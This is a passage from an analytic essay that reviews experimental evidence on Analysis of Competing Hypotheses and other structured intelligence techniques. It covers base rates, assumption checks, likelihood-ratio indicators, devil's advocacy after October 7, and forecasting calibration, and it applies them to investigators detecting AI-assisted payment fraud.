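In a common version of ACH, analysts rate each item from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent), with 0 for neutral or irrelevant items. They then add up only the negative ratings. Mandel and colleagues give an example with two hypotheses and five items of evidence.

| Evidence | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 0 |
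| Item 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Item 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 5 | −2 | −1 |
| **ACH score (negatives only)** | **−2** | **−1** |

Four of the five items strongly support A, and almost nothing supports B. ACH still ranks B first because B's total inconsistency is lower.

Under probability theory, the analyst instead asks how much more probable each item would be if A were true than if B were true. Suppose items 1, 2 and 4 are each three times as probable under A, item 3 is twice as probable under A, and item 5 is twice as probable under B. If the items are independent, the ratios multiply to 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × ½ = 27, so the evidence favours A by 27 to 1. These ratios are invented, because ACH has no rule for converting a rating of 2 or −1 into a ratio, but any plausible set would favour A.

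Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of Karl Popper, the philosopher of science who argued that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. Popper was referring to universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes. Intelligence analysts mostly deal with particular claims, such as "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon" or "these 20 accounts belong to a fraud group", and a single contrary fact seldom refutes these.

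The rule has some merit, because an investigator can easily collect ten facts that suggest fraud and not notice that all ten would be just as true of a debt collector. But step 4 already deals with that mistake by removing evidence that fits every hypothesis equally. Some of the remaining rows will fit one hypothesis very well and have little bearing on the others, and the ACH score gives them no weight.

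The score also depends on how readily each analyst uses the strongest rating. In another example from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five items count mildly against A, at −1 each, and that three items count more heavily against B. A's total is −5 for all of them. One analyst is quick to give −2 and scores B at −6. A more sparing colleague gives −2 twice and −1 once, which makes −5, and the most reluctant gives −1 each time, which makes −3. The method therefore favours A for the first analyst, declares a tie for the second and favours B for the third, although the three agree about the evidence. (The published text gives the first and third results the wrong way round.)

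### How base rates drop out

A base rate is how common something is before anyone considers the particular evidence. None of ACH's eight steps asks for one.

Suppose fraudsters run 2 per cent of the account groups that send payment reminders, and legitimate debt collectors run the rest. A reviewer notices that one group has a feature five times as common among fraudsters' groups. The feature raises the odds of fraud from 1:49 to 5:49, a probability of about 9 per cent. In an ACH matrix, it would count against the debt collector hypothesis but not the fraud hypothesis, so fraud would come out as the most likely explanation. The reviewer could add the base rate as another row, but the procedure does not prompt them to.

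Mandel and colleagues gave participants a problem in which base rates matter. A captured man belonged to one of four tribes in an invented region called Zuma, and participants judged how likely he was to belong to each. They learned each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and the languages he spoke. For each fact, they also learned what percentage of each tribe it applied to.

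| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Probability if the shares were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 36% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 16% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 33% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 15% |

The researchers calculated the correct probabilities by treating the 12 facts as independent of each other within each tribe. The last column shows the same calculation as if every tribe were the same size. Someone who weighed all 12 facts perfectly but forgot the population shares would choose Acanda, the least likely tribe.

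### Fifty British analysts

The participants were 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned 25 to learn ACH in a half-day course and then use it on the Zuma problem. The other 25 approached the problem however they liked and took the course afterwards.

The untrained group's probabilities missed the correct ones by 21 percentage points on average, slightly better than the ACH group's 26. Random guesses would have missed by 33. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 points in ACH's favour to 11 points against it. The experiment therefore does not establish that ACH does harm, but it suggests that any benefit on this kind of problem is small, because even a 2-point improvement would reduce the untrained group's error by only about a tenth.

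ACH did not help with elementary consistency either. The probabilities of the four tribes should add up to 100 per cent. They added up to 154 per cent on average in the untrained group and 177 per cent in the ACH group. (Statistical correction worked much better than ACH: adjusting the totals and then averaging all 50 analysts' answers cut the error by 61 per cent.)

The ACH group was clearly better at judging how useful each of the 12 facts was. When the researchers compared everyone's ratings with a mathematical measure of usefulness, the correlation was 0.68 for the ACH group and 0.17 for the untrained group. But within the ACH group, the analysts who judged usefulness best were hardly any more accurate about the tribes, whereas better judges of usefulness in the untrained group were more accurate. Mandel and colleagues did not expect this result and want someone to replicate it. They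 tentatively suggest that working along the rows teaches people to assess each item, but that the scoring rule then gives them a poor way to combine those assessments.

Dhami and colleagues examined the written work of the same 50 analysts. Three of the 25 in the ACH group had used the base rates, compared with 13 of the 25 who worked without ACH. Nearly half of the untrained analysts neglected base rates too, so the error is common, but the ACH training seems to have made it more common.

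The written work also showed that only 5 of the 25 analysts in the ACH group followed the technique's most distinctive instruction, which is to rely solely on inconsistent evidence. Another 19 added up both consistent and inconsistent evidence, which Dhami and colleagues think was a better strategy than the one they had learned. Fifteen of the ACH group checked how sensitive their conclusions were to critical items, compared with only one untrained analyst. However, 9 of the ACH group reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices.

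Nine of 25 ACH analysts and 8 of 24 untrained analysts named the right tribe, compared with about a quarter expected from guessing. The main lesson may be that both groups found the problem hard. That also makes the experiment less informative about ACH, because a difference between two groups is hard to detect when neither does much better than chance.

The people tested were half-trained and ignored the instructions, as a defender of ACH could object. But a developer would face the same difficulty, since its investigators would probably also get a short course and then improvise. Using a method consistently may have helped. Among the 34 analysts whose consistency the researchers could judge, 4 of the 5 who applied their scoring rule consistently chose the right tribe, compared with 9 of the other 29. But four of the five consistent analysts were in the untrained group and had made up their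 own rules.

### Overlapping and uncertain evidence

Two later experiments gave ACH other kinds of problem, using members of the Canadian public instead of professional analysts.

Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with a method that breaks a calculation from probability theory into smaller parts. Neither improved accuracy, so replacing ACH with a better-founded procedure is not enough. ACH also made people's probabilities less coherent. Two pieces of evidence in the experiment always went together, so the second added no information. ACH users tended to count both in full, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to see. Investigators at a developer could make the same mistake if two detection tools flagged an account for the same activity, because the two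 flags would occupy separate rows in an ACH matrix and look like independent confirmation.

Karvetski and Mandel wanted a task closer to real intelligence work than the Zuma problem, which had supplied exact percentages and used an imaginary truth serum to make the answers perfectly reliable. They recruited 227 university graduates online and gave each one six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or an unaffiliated street artist. Each case included a background check, in which one answer was described as "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants of varying reliability. About half the participants used ACH, on a form that calculated each item's score.

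There was no correct answer to measure accuracy against, so the researchers tested whether people were consistent with themselves. Participants had stated beforehand what probabilities they attached to terms such as "likely", so the researchers could calculate what each person should conclude from those probabilities. ACH users came no closer to this than the others. The six cases also formed three pairs, identical except that the roles of gang member and street artist were swapped. Answers within a pair should have mirrored each other, but they differed by an average of 22 percentage points among ACH users and 18 among the rest, a small difference on the border of statistical significance. ACH users also gave weight to claims they considered no better than a coin toss, which had about a third as much effect on their scores as claims they considered certain.

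These participants had seen only a one-slide introduction to ACH, so the result is weak evidence about experts. It is still evidence against the common belief that a fixed procedure at least makes judgement more reliable.

### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

ACH's results on confirmation bias are not much better than its results on probabilities. Bias is perhaps the fairer test, because Heuer designed ACH to counter it.

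Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with 24 professionals, half of whom had experience of intelligence analysis. They presented evidence in stages, with later evidence supporting a hypothesis that the early evidence had contradicted, and examined whether people who had become confident in a hypothesis then read new evidence as more favourable to it. ACH reduced this tendency in people without analytic experience but not in the analysts, partly because the analysts were less biased to begin with. It did not seem to make anyone readier to switch hypotheses. None of these results is secure, because the study spread only 24 people over four conditions and some of those who were not supposed to use ACH already knew it.

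In Martha Whitesmith's experiment with 7 British intelligence staff and 39 university staff and students, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not reduce confirmation bias or stop people from being swayed by the order in which they received the evidence. Whitesmith has argued that a sample of under 50 does not automatically make such an experiment too weak, since much of the published research on these biases used samples of that size. Her general point is fair, but small effects would still be easy to miss with so few participants.

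*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) summarises a larger experiment that Enide Maegherman and colleagues ran in 2020 with 191 law students. The students read about a suspect who appeared guilty, then chose what further evidence to collect. One group learned ACH and the other only read about cognitive bias. Both groups asked more questions that might clear the suspect than questions that might incriminate him, and they lowered their estimates of his guilt by similar amounts. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

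Participants in these experiments often showed little bias for ACH to remove. Dhami and her co-authors found the same among 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, who were given problems designed to reveal how they weighed evidence. Two-thirds balanced the evidence for and against each hypothesis, and only 19 per cent relied solely on supporting evidence. A separate experiment with 161 staff and students at a British university cast doubt on the layout of ACH's matrix, which puts hypotheses in the columns and evidence in the rows. With that layout, 62 per cent chose the answer that indicated reliance on supporting evidence alone, compared with 39 per cent when the rows and columns were swapped. Swapping them may be an easy way to improve ACH, if other researchers can reproduce the result.

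Analysts may still suffer from confirmation bias. The Dutch participants received matrices with every item already marked as consistent or inconsistent. The Israeli officers who dismissed Hamas's attack plan had no such help, and their assumptions had already limited the evidence they could have put in a matrix.

### Why reviewers disagree

In a review published in 2024, John Wilcox and David Mandel found seven articles describing six experiments on ACH. They concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgement and may harm it, though some parts of it might be useful. They advise intelligence organisations not to make ACH training or use compulsory.

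Mandel is not neutral on this question, as he co-wrote four of the seven articles, which cover three of the six experiments. But the other three experiments, by Lehner, Whitesmith and Maegherman and their colleagues, did not find an overall benefit either. Their main result in ACH's favour is that Lehner's inexperienced participants showed less bias.

Coulthart came to the opposite conclusion in a 2017 article on 12 core techniques. He judged ACH effective and called its evidence base highly credible. His dissertation had reported moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. Mandel and colleagues call the 2017 conclusion unwarranted.

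Timing is part of the explanation, since five of the six experiments that Wilcox and Mandel reviewed appeared after Coulthart's article. The early studies of ACH were also poorly suited to measuring its effect. In one, nine groups of three students all used a version of ACH, so there was no comparison group. Another, with 27 junior engineers, compared ACH with techniques not mainly meant for testing hypotheses.

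The reviewers also defined success differently. Mandel and colleagues complain that nearly all the early studies measured bias or other features of the reasoning and left out accuracy. In Lehner's experiment, ACH reduced bias among inexperienced participants but did not help the analysts. That result favours ACH if reducing bias counts as success, but not if the test is whether working analysts reach more accurate conclusions. Coulthart also used a broader method, a systematic review of a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. This method is better suited to showing that the ideas behind a technique have support than to showing that the complete eight-step procedure works.

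The two sides are closer on the value of disconfirming evidence than their verdicts suggest. Coulthart found that weighing evidence appears to matter more than looking for disconfirming evidence, and his own small experiment with 21 graduate students supported this. The finding raises doubts about analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which scores hypotheses only by the evidence against them.

The later experiments are better evidence on whether ACH improves accuracy, because they compared it with an alternative and several had a right answer to check against. Folker's favourable result from 2000 is a reason for some caution, but it is one early comparison against several later ones. A developer therefore has no good reason to make its investigators use ACH. It could still ask them to write down rival explanations and check which evidence would change their minds, as long as nobody decides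 the case by adding up the minus signs.

### What the experiments cannot show

The evidence against ACH is also thin. According to a reader's notes on the Wilcox and Mandel review, posted on the annotation site Hypothesis (2024), the six experiments had 685 participants in total, and only 69 were intelligence analysts or staff. Fifty of those 69 came from a single organisation in Britain. The reader also suggests that Heuer's ideas may have spread so widely that analysts now avoid confirmation bias without using his matrix. If so, the experiments would underestimate what he achieved, but a developer would still gain little from teaching ACH today.

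The untrained analysts in the Zuma experiment also had some structure to follow, so the experiment did not compare ACH with pure intuition. Their instructions, in two or three sentences, were to consider the relative likelihood of every hypothesis, name the most useful evidence and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. These steps are among the best parts of ACH. Of the 25 untrained analysts, 14 also drew a table with the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows. The experiment therefore suggests that the full procedure adds little to a good set of questions. It did not compare either approach with a tired reviewer writing down the first explanation that comes to mind.

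Mandel and colleagues expect critics to object that the task was artificial, because real analysts rarely have exact percentages and their evidence may be missing, ambiguous or deliberately misleading. They reply that if ACH does not help with a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a messy one. This is persuasive about the scoring rule, since vaguer evidence would not correct the rule's errors, but less persuasive about the uses of ACH that a tidy problem leaves out. Heuer recommended the method for controversial questions, where analysts want a record of what they considered. A matrix might help a manager spot a doubtful assumption in a colleague's case, or help two investigators find the row on which they disagree. Dhami and colleagues say there is little evidence so far about whether ACH helps people work together.

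For new kinds of AI misuse, the most serious limitation of these studies is that the researchers supplied the hypotheses. The Zuma problem named four tribes, and 48 of the 50 analysts listed all four. The graffiti cases had two possible answers. Analysts didn't have to think of a hypothesis themselves in either task. A matrix can rank only the explanations that someone has put in it, and one will always rank first, however badly they all fit the evidence. If a reviewer lists spam, debt collection and small businesses for the 20 accounts, one of the three will have the lowest score even if the accounts belong to a type of fraud that is new to the company. Analysts can add hypotheses at step 4, but they have to think of them without help from the technique.

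The participants also knew they had a case to solve. None of the experiments tested whether ACH helps people notice that something, such as 20 unremarkable accounts among millions, deserves investigation.

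## What else can structured techniques do?

Defenders of structured techniques respond to the disappointing experiments on ACH by arguing that accuracy was never the main purpose. They say the techniques make analysts consider more possibilities, leave a record that colleagues can check and give dissenters a recognised way to object. An AI developer might want these benefits even if the techniques didn't make its investigators more accurate. The evidence for the benefits is patchy, but some of the techniques take only an hour or two, so a team can reasonably try those without much proof.

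### Considering more possibilities

In a pilot review published in 2016, RAND checked 63 American intelligence papers for signs of structured techniques and found them in 18: 6 of 29 long CIA assessments, 8 of 20 papers in a mixed sample from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and 4 of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies. Most of the other papers predicted a single outcome and assumed that current trends would continue. The 18 covered a broader range of outcomes and of consequences for the United States.

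This result is close to true by definition. The most common technique in the sample was writing alternative scenarios, and a paper built around several scenarios will describe more than one future. Analysts who chose to write scenarios may also have been more open to alternatives already. The reviewers did not check whether the wider range included what later happened, and they warned against applying their conclusions to American intelligence in general. They could also have missed techniques that a paper used but did not mention. The agencies did not fund a larger study.

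Brainstorming is a more direct way to find new explanations, which ACH cannot supply. A 2023 review of the research on three prominent techniques found empirical support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but not for ACH. Brainstorming is usually done as a group discussion, as RAND describes it, but this may not be the best form. Coulthart's *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* found that working face to face makes people less creative, and his small student experiment found the same. Other researchers have compared groups with the same number of people working alone. The people working alone produced more ideas in total, even after the researchers removed duplicates.

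Investigators looking at the 20 accounts that send payment reminders should therefore each write down what the accounts might be before discussing them. One investigator may think of a fraud the company has never seen, and would be less likely to mention it after a senior colleague had said "spam".

### Leaving a record

Kristian Gustafson, who studies intelligence at Brunel University in London, defends the techniques for their transparency in an article for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum. He calls them "thinking tools" and argues that critics who complain about accuracy misunderstand what the techniques are for. A commander who can see the assumptions, evidence and rejected alternatives behind an assessment can judge how far to trust it, which a bare expert opinion doesn't allow. Reviewers can also return to a written assessment after the event to find where the reasoning went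 wrong, which gives analysts the feedback they need to improve.

A developer would benefit in the same ways. A manager deciding whether to spend a month on the 20 accounts could see that the case depended on, say, a single unusual feature. If the accounts turned out to belong to fraudsters, the team could find out why somebody had ruled out fraud.

Gustafson also claims that structured reasoning reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgement even when it improves accuracy only modestly. But that is still a claim about accuracy, in the cases where accuracy matters most, and he cites no test of it. He suggests that rigorous structured assessment may explain why American and British analysts foresaw Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine when the French and Germans did not. The countries may also have collected different intelligence, so the comparison proves little.

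A record is also misleading if it does not show how the analyst really reached the conclusion. In the British experiment on ACH, some analysts reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices. A manager who trusted the matrix would have misunderstood the judgement. But the researchers could spot the mismatch only because the analysts had written their reasoning down, and a colleague reviewing a fraud case could spot one in the same way.

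### Checking an assumption

In a key assumptions check, analysts list the beliefs that a judgement depends on and question each one. RAND describes a CIA paper that identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each assumption, the analysts assessed the evidence for and against it, noted gaps in their information and worked out what would follow if it was wrong. They also looked for signs that the assumption was no longer correct. For each one, an appendix recorded their confidence in it, any dissenting views and how much the conclusion depended on it.

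Suppose a developer's investigators believe that the payment fraud needs a human operator at every step, because victims ask questions and somebody has to answer them. Their check might look like this:

1. State the assumption precisely enough to be wrong. "Fraudsters still need people" is too vague. A better version is "No group can run this fraud unless a person reads each victim's reply and decides what to send next."
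2. Say what depends on it. If every victim takes up a person's time, a small group can harm only so many people, and the team can safely leave small groups until later.
3. Give the evidence for it. In earlier cases, the accounts went quiet at night and their users often corrected the model's drafts.
4. Give the evidence against it. In the espionage operation that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attacker needed little human help. The earlier fraud cases also involved older models.
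5. Note the gaps. The developer cannot see messages that pass only through other companies' services, so it may not know whether a person is stepping in there.
6. Work out what happens if it is wrong. One fraudster could deal with thousands of victims, and the number of accounts would no longer be a good guide to the harm.
7. Choose indicators that would show the assumption failing.

Steps 3 and 4 matter particularly for AI misuse. The investigators' belief may have been right when they formed it, but models have improved since then, and nobody may have rechecked it. The Israeli officers who thought Hamas's attack plan was beyond the group's abilities had a similar problem, because an adversary's abilities can grow while the assessment of them stays the same.

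### Choosing indicators

An indicator is an observable event, chosen in advance, that would be more likely if a given threat were developing. RAND found that some indicators in the papers it reviewed were so general that analysts would have struggled to detect or measure them. "The fraud is becoming more sophisticated" is too general. "One account is holding more conversations at once than a person could follow" is better because an investigator can check it against the company's records.

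A good indicator must also be diagnostic, or much more likely under one explanation than under another. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of seeing the indicator if the fraud is automated, divided by the probability of seeing it if a person is involved at every step. An indicator with a ratio of 1 is useless for telling the two apart.

The table below gives invented figures for three possible signs. In this example, the investigators start by giving any one fraud group a 5 per cent chance of being automated.

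| Sign | Automated groups that show it | Human-run groups that show it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of automation if seen | Chance of automation if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, polite messages | 95% | 95% | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Activity at every hour of the day | 90% | 30% | 3 | 14% | under 1% |
| More conversations at once than a person could follow | 60% | 2% | 30 | 61% | 2% |

A 5 per cent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 30 gives odds of 30 to 19, or a 61 per cent chance. Fluent messages do not change the estimate, because in this example they are equally common in both kinds of group, though they may alarm a reviewer who remembers when fraudsters wrote badly. Activity at every hour is only weak evidence of automation, because human groups can work in shifts. Going quiet every night is stronger evidence against automation, and lowers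 the chance that a group is automated to below 1 per cent.

Investigators who saw the last two signs together might multiply 3 by 30 and conclude that the odds of automation had risen 90-fold, which would raise its probability to 83 per cent. That is correct only if the signs are independent within each kind of group. They may well not be, because a large team of people sharing one account could produce both signs, so multiplying would count some of the same evidence twice.

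Even a strong indicator will produce false alarms. If 10 of 200 fraud groups were automated, the sign with a ratio of 30 would appear in about 6 of them and in about 4 of the human-run groups. If the assumption were correct and all 200 groups were human-run, the sign would still appear in about 4. Seeing it is therefore a reason to investigate the group, but not to abandon the assumption. One confirmed exception would refute the assumption, however, because it is that *no* group can run the fraud without a person.

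An investigator who is certain that automation is impossible gives it starting odds of zero. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no indicator can change that investigator's mind. Before drawing up the list of indicators, a team should find out whether its members see any chance that the assumption is wrong.

A team will rarely know the true percentages. It can use old cases to estimate them for human-run groups, but it has to guess them for automated groups until it finds some of those groups. Rough guesses can still help the team tell a ratio of about 1 from one of about 30. Investigators often ask how well a sign fits the threat they fear, but to estimate the ratio they also have to ask how often they would see the sign if that threat were absent.

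RAND also notes that indicators rely on historical precedents and may miss a break with the past. A fraud that works in a way nobody on the team has imagined might not trigger any of them. Still, a list of indicators written in advance makes it harder to explain away a sign when it appears, or to claim afterwards that it was obvious all along.

### Devil's advocacy

A devil's advocate attacks the assumptions behind the prevailing judgement and builds the best available case for another explanation. A developer could ask one investigator to spend a few days arguing that the payment fraud already runs without people.

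American intelligence agencies considered making devil's advocacy routine after they failed to foresee the 1973 war. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil’s Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, describes how William Colby, then director of central intelligence, wanted to build "an automatic challenge" into analysis. His staff interviewed current and former managers and found that most opposed a permanent arrangement. Some thought that advocates would drift towards extreme positions because everyone knew they were playing a role. One asked what policymakers should do with a dissent that the agencies had no reason to believe. Many preferred colleagues to raise objections while a paper was still in draft. Colby's staff also found that managers preferred the versions least likely to have a real effect.

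In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, one of Colby's deputies, suggested a compromise in which the agencies would appoint an advocate only when a paper was unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious damage if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal. Wilson's rule would suit a developer, which has too few investigators to challenge every judgement. The assumption about human operators would qualify because a mistake about it could do serious damage.

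Richard Shryock, who led the American review of the 1973 failure, thought an advocate should mainly help the analysts by pointing out what they might have overlooked. He cared less about the advocate's expertise than about having someone who did not share the analysts' preconceptions. By that standard, a developer might do better to borrow someone from another team than to appoint its leading fraud specialist.

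Research on whether devil's advocacy works is mixed. The 2023 review and Coulthart both count it among the supported techniques, but RAND cites studies in which it did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already held. Coulthart also found that conflict tends to improve analysis, though his experiment did not confirm this. People may respond differently to a colleague who sincerely disagrees than to one who is performing disagreement, which could explain the mixed results. If so, a developer that already has a sincere doubter on staff should give that person the role of devil's advocate.

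### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israeli military intelligence has had a devil's advocate unit since soon after the 1973 war. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report that the unit's head issued four warnings in the three weeks before Hamas's attack. He sent written warnings on September 21 and 26, 2023, which he said went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government. He also made his case at an annual intelligence meeting on September 26 and at a debate before the head of military intelligence the next day.

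The report relies on a letter the officer wrote that December, when he had an obvious interest in showing he had been right. But he gave exact dates and described large audiences, so others could have contradicted him.

He challenged the right assumption by arguing that Hamas no longer wanted quiet and would soon start a confrontation. His reasons were that Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and that the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery. The passages that The Times of Israel quotes are a strategic warning. They cover why Hamas might want to fight, but not how, when or on what scale. Israel and armed groups in Gaza had fought several short rounds, mostly with rockets and air strikes, so an official could have accepted his whole argument and still prepared for another short round.

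The unit was also weak. Hanauer and Connell report that it consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. Bar (2024) writes in *7 October* that the army had reduced the unit's size and its commander's rank, and that the unit had lost its relevance by the time of the attack. More staff might have helped it connect its argument about Hamas's motives with the attack plan.

The unit also faced the less obvious problem that officials expect a devil's advocate to disagree. If they think he would have written the same note whether or not Hamas was preparing for war, the note has a likelihood ratio of 1 for them and gives them no reason to change their minds. An advocate can avoid this by saying which arguments he believes and by pointing to evidence that readers can check. At a developer, the note "I was asked to argue that this fraud is automated" would be much less persuasive than a list of accounts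 holding more conversations than a person could follow.

Supporters of the unit might object to judging it by whether it prevented the attack. According to a book on the unit's history, reviewed in INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, the unit succeeds if it encourages competition between interpretations, whether or not its own assessments prove correct. The book also found that the unit was more effective when the head of military intelligence trusted its leader. The unit's influence is therefore fragile, because it depends on the approval of the person whose organisation it criticises.

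The unit does not seem to have done well by this standard either. Hanauer and Connell know of no one senior who asked for an alternative analysis of the intelligence on Gaza before the morning of the attack, when the chief of staff ordered one. Their account also mentions no serious argument among analysts in response to the four warnings. A developer that appointed an advocate could measure success in a similar way, by counting how often a challenge led someone to search the records again or change a priority.

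### Did Israel have too little structured analysis?

In their study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, Hanauer and Connell argue that Israel's limited use of structured techniques contributed to the failure. They think training would have helped analysts argue against conventional wisdom, and that without a formal process the dissenters remained outsiders. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures*, an opinion article, also recommends teaching the techniques to every analyst instead of relying on "lone designated contrarians".

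Their most convincing suggestion is a war game. A game based on Hamas's plan could have tested the belief that the group was unable to carry it out. They also recommend "What If?" analysis, in which analysts imagine that an unexpected event has happened and work backwards to what must have led to it. Israeli analysts might have imagined a successful mass attack, listed the training Hamas would have needed, and compared that list with the exercises they were watching. The army found that nobody had asked whether the prevailing assumption was wrong, which supports the idea that this kind of analysis was missing.

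It is much less clear that more structured analysis would have changed the outcome. Hanauer and Connell rely partly on RAND's finding about a broader range of outcomes, but that finding came from a small pilot that did not examine accuracy. Israel was also using some of the techniques they recommend. Besides the devil's advocate, the army had red teams, which largely agreed with the prevailing view.

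Israel also had people with the right answer. The sergeant in Unit 8200 had already checked Hamas's exercises against its attack plan, much as an analyst would with a list of indicators, and her superiors rejected her conclusion. Hanauer and Connell concede that the devil's advocate unit might not have persuaded senior officers, whatever its resources.

Structured techniques might still have helped if the senior officers had taken part. Someone who has played the defender in a war game and lost may find the plan harder to dismiss than someone who has read a memo about it. This is speculation, as nobody has tested it on the Israeli case. But a developer could apply the idea with little effort by having managers help choose the indicators. They could agree in advance that if one group starts holding more conversations than a person could follow, an investigator will drop other work for two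 days to look into it.

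## Can forecasting warn of new kinds of misuse?

Investigators who have agreed on an indicator still don't know how likely it is to appear. Forecasters estimate the probability that a clearly defined event will happen by a certain date, and later check whether it did. Several methods that take few resources have made such forecasts more accurate in tests. But most of the tests covered events that somebody had already thought to ask about and that were not especially rare, so they are only partial evidence that forecasting can warn a developer of misuse it has never seen.

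### The forecasting tournaments

Between 2011 and 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which sponsors research for American intelligence agencies, ran tournaments in which five university-based groups competed to forecast world events. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before January 1, 2012. A group called the Good Judgment Project produced the best forecasts in each of the first two years, and ran experiments with its volunteers to learn what made forecasts more accurate.

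*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the results for those two years. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to about 45 minutes of training, which taught them to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. They also assigned some people to work alone and others to teams that shared information on a website. After the first year they put the 60 best performers, about 2 per cent of the total, in elite teams and called these people superforecasters.

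They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not). If someone gives an event a 90 per cent chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who always answers 50 per cent to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

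Forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70 per cent likely has an expected score of 0.42 if they say 70 per cent, 0.50 if they say 50 per cent and 0.60 if they say it is certain.

The table gives average scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
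|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The first column matters most for warning, because a forecast that becomes accurate only in the last week leaves little time to act. Untrained people working alone began little better than 50-50. Teamwork generally helped more than training. The superforecasters did best by far, but they were both selected for skill and grouped together, so the table does not show how much of their advantage came from grouping.

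*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training had a small but consistent effect, improving Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent in each of the four years. In the first year, the researchers also tested a course on building scenarios and questioning assumptions, modelled on the training that intelligence analysts already received. It helped, but less than the course on probability did. This gives a developer with only one hour for training a reason to use it on base rates.

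The project also gained from how it combined its volunteers' answers. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the project beat the simple average of the crowd by selecting talented forecasters, training them, putting them in teams and statistically pooling their answers.

### Correcting forecasts after people make them

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from about six years of Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts put 94 per cent of the events on the right side of 50 per cent, but they were underconfident. Events they thought likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic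 Intelligence*, a larger follow-up, again found good calibration and underconfidence.

Underconfidence is easy to correct by moving forecasts away from 50 per cent. Mandel and Barnes replaced each probability *f* with *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ), where *a* sets how far the forecasts move. At *a* = 2.2, which worked best, a 75 per cent forecast becomes 92 per cent and a 25 per cent forecast becomes 8 per cent. The average distance from perfect calibration fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They chose 2.2 by trying different values on the same forecasts, so the correction would probably do less well on new ones.

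They also tried a simpler version that used only the points on the analysts' own scale. It worked nearly as well, but it turned every 10 per cent forecast into 0. A misuse team should not copy this rounding, because a new kind of misuse may well first be raised as a 10 per cent possibility, and rounding that to zero would rule it out for good.

Probabilities can also contradict each other, as they did when British analysts judged which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, which cut the mean error from 23 percentage points to 15. They then averaged all 50 analysts' adjusted answers, which cut the error to 9 points, a total reduction of 61 per cent.

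The method is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose three investigators judge whether the 20 accounts sending payment reminders belong to a fraud group, a debt collector or unrelated small businesses. Only one of these explanations can be true.

| | Stated probabilities | Total | Adjusted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator 1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Investigator 2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
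| Investigator 3 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| **Average of adjusted probabilities** | | | **0.47, 0.30, 0.23** |

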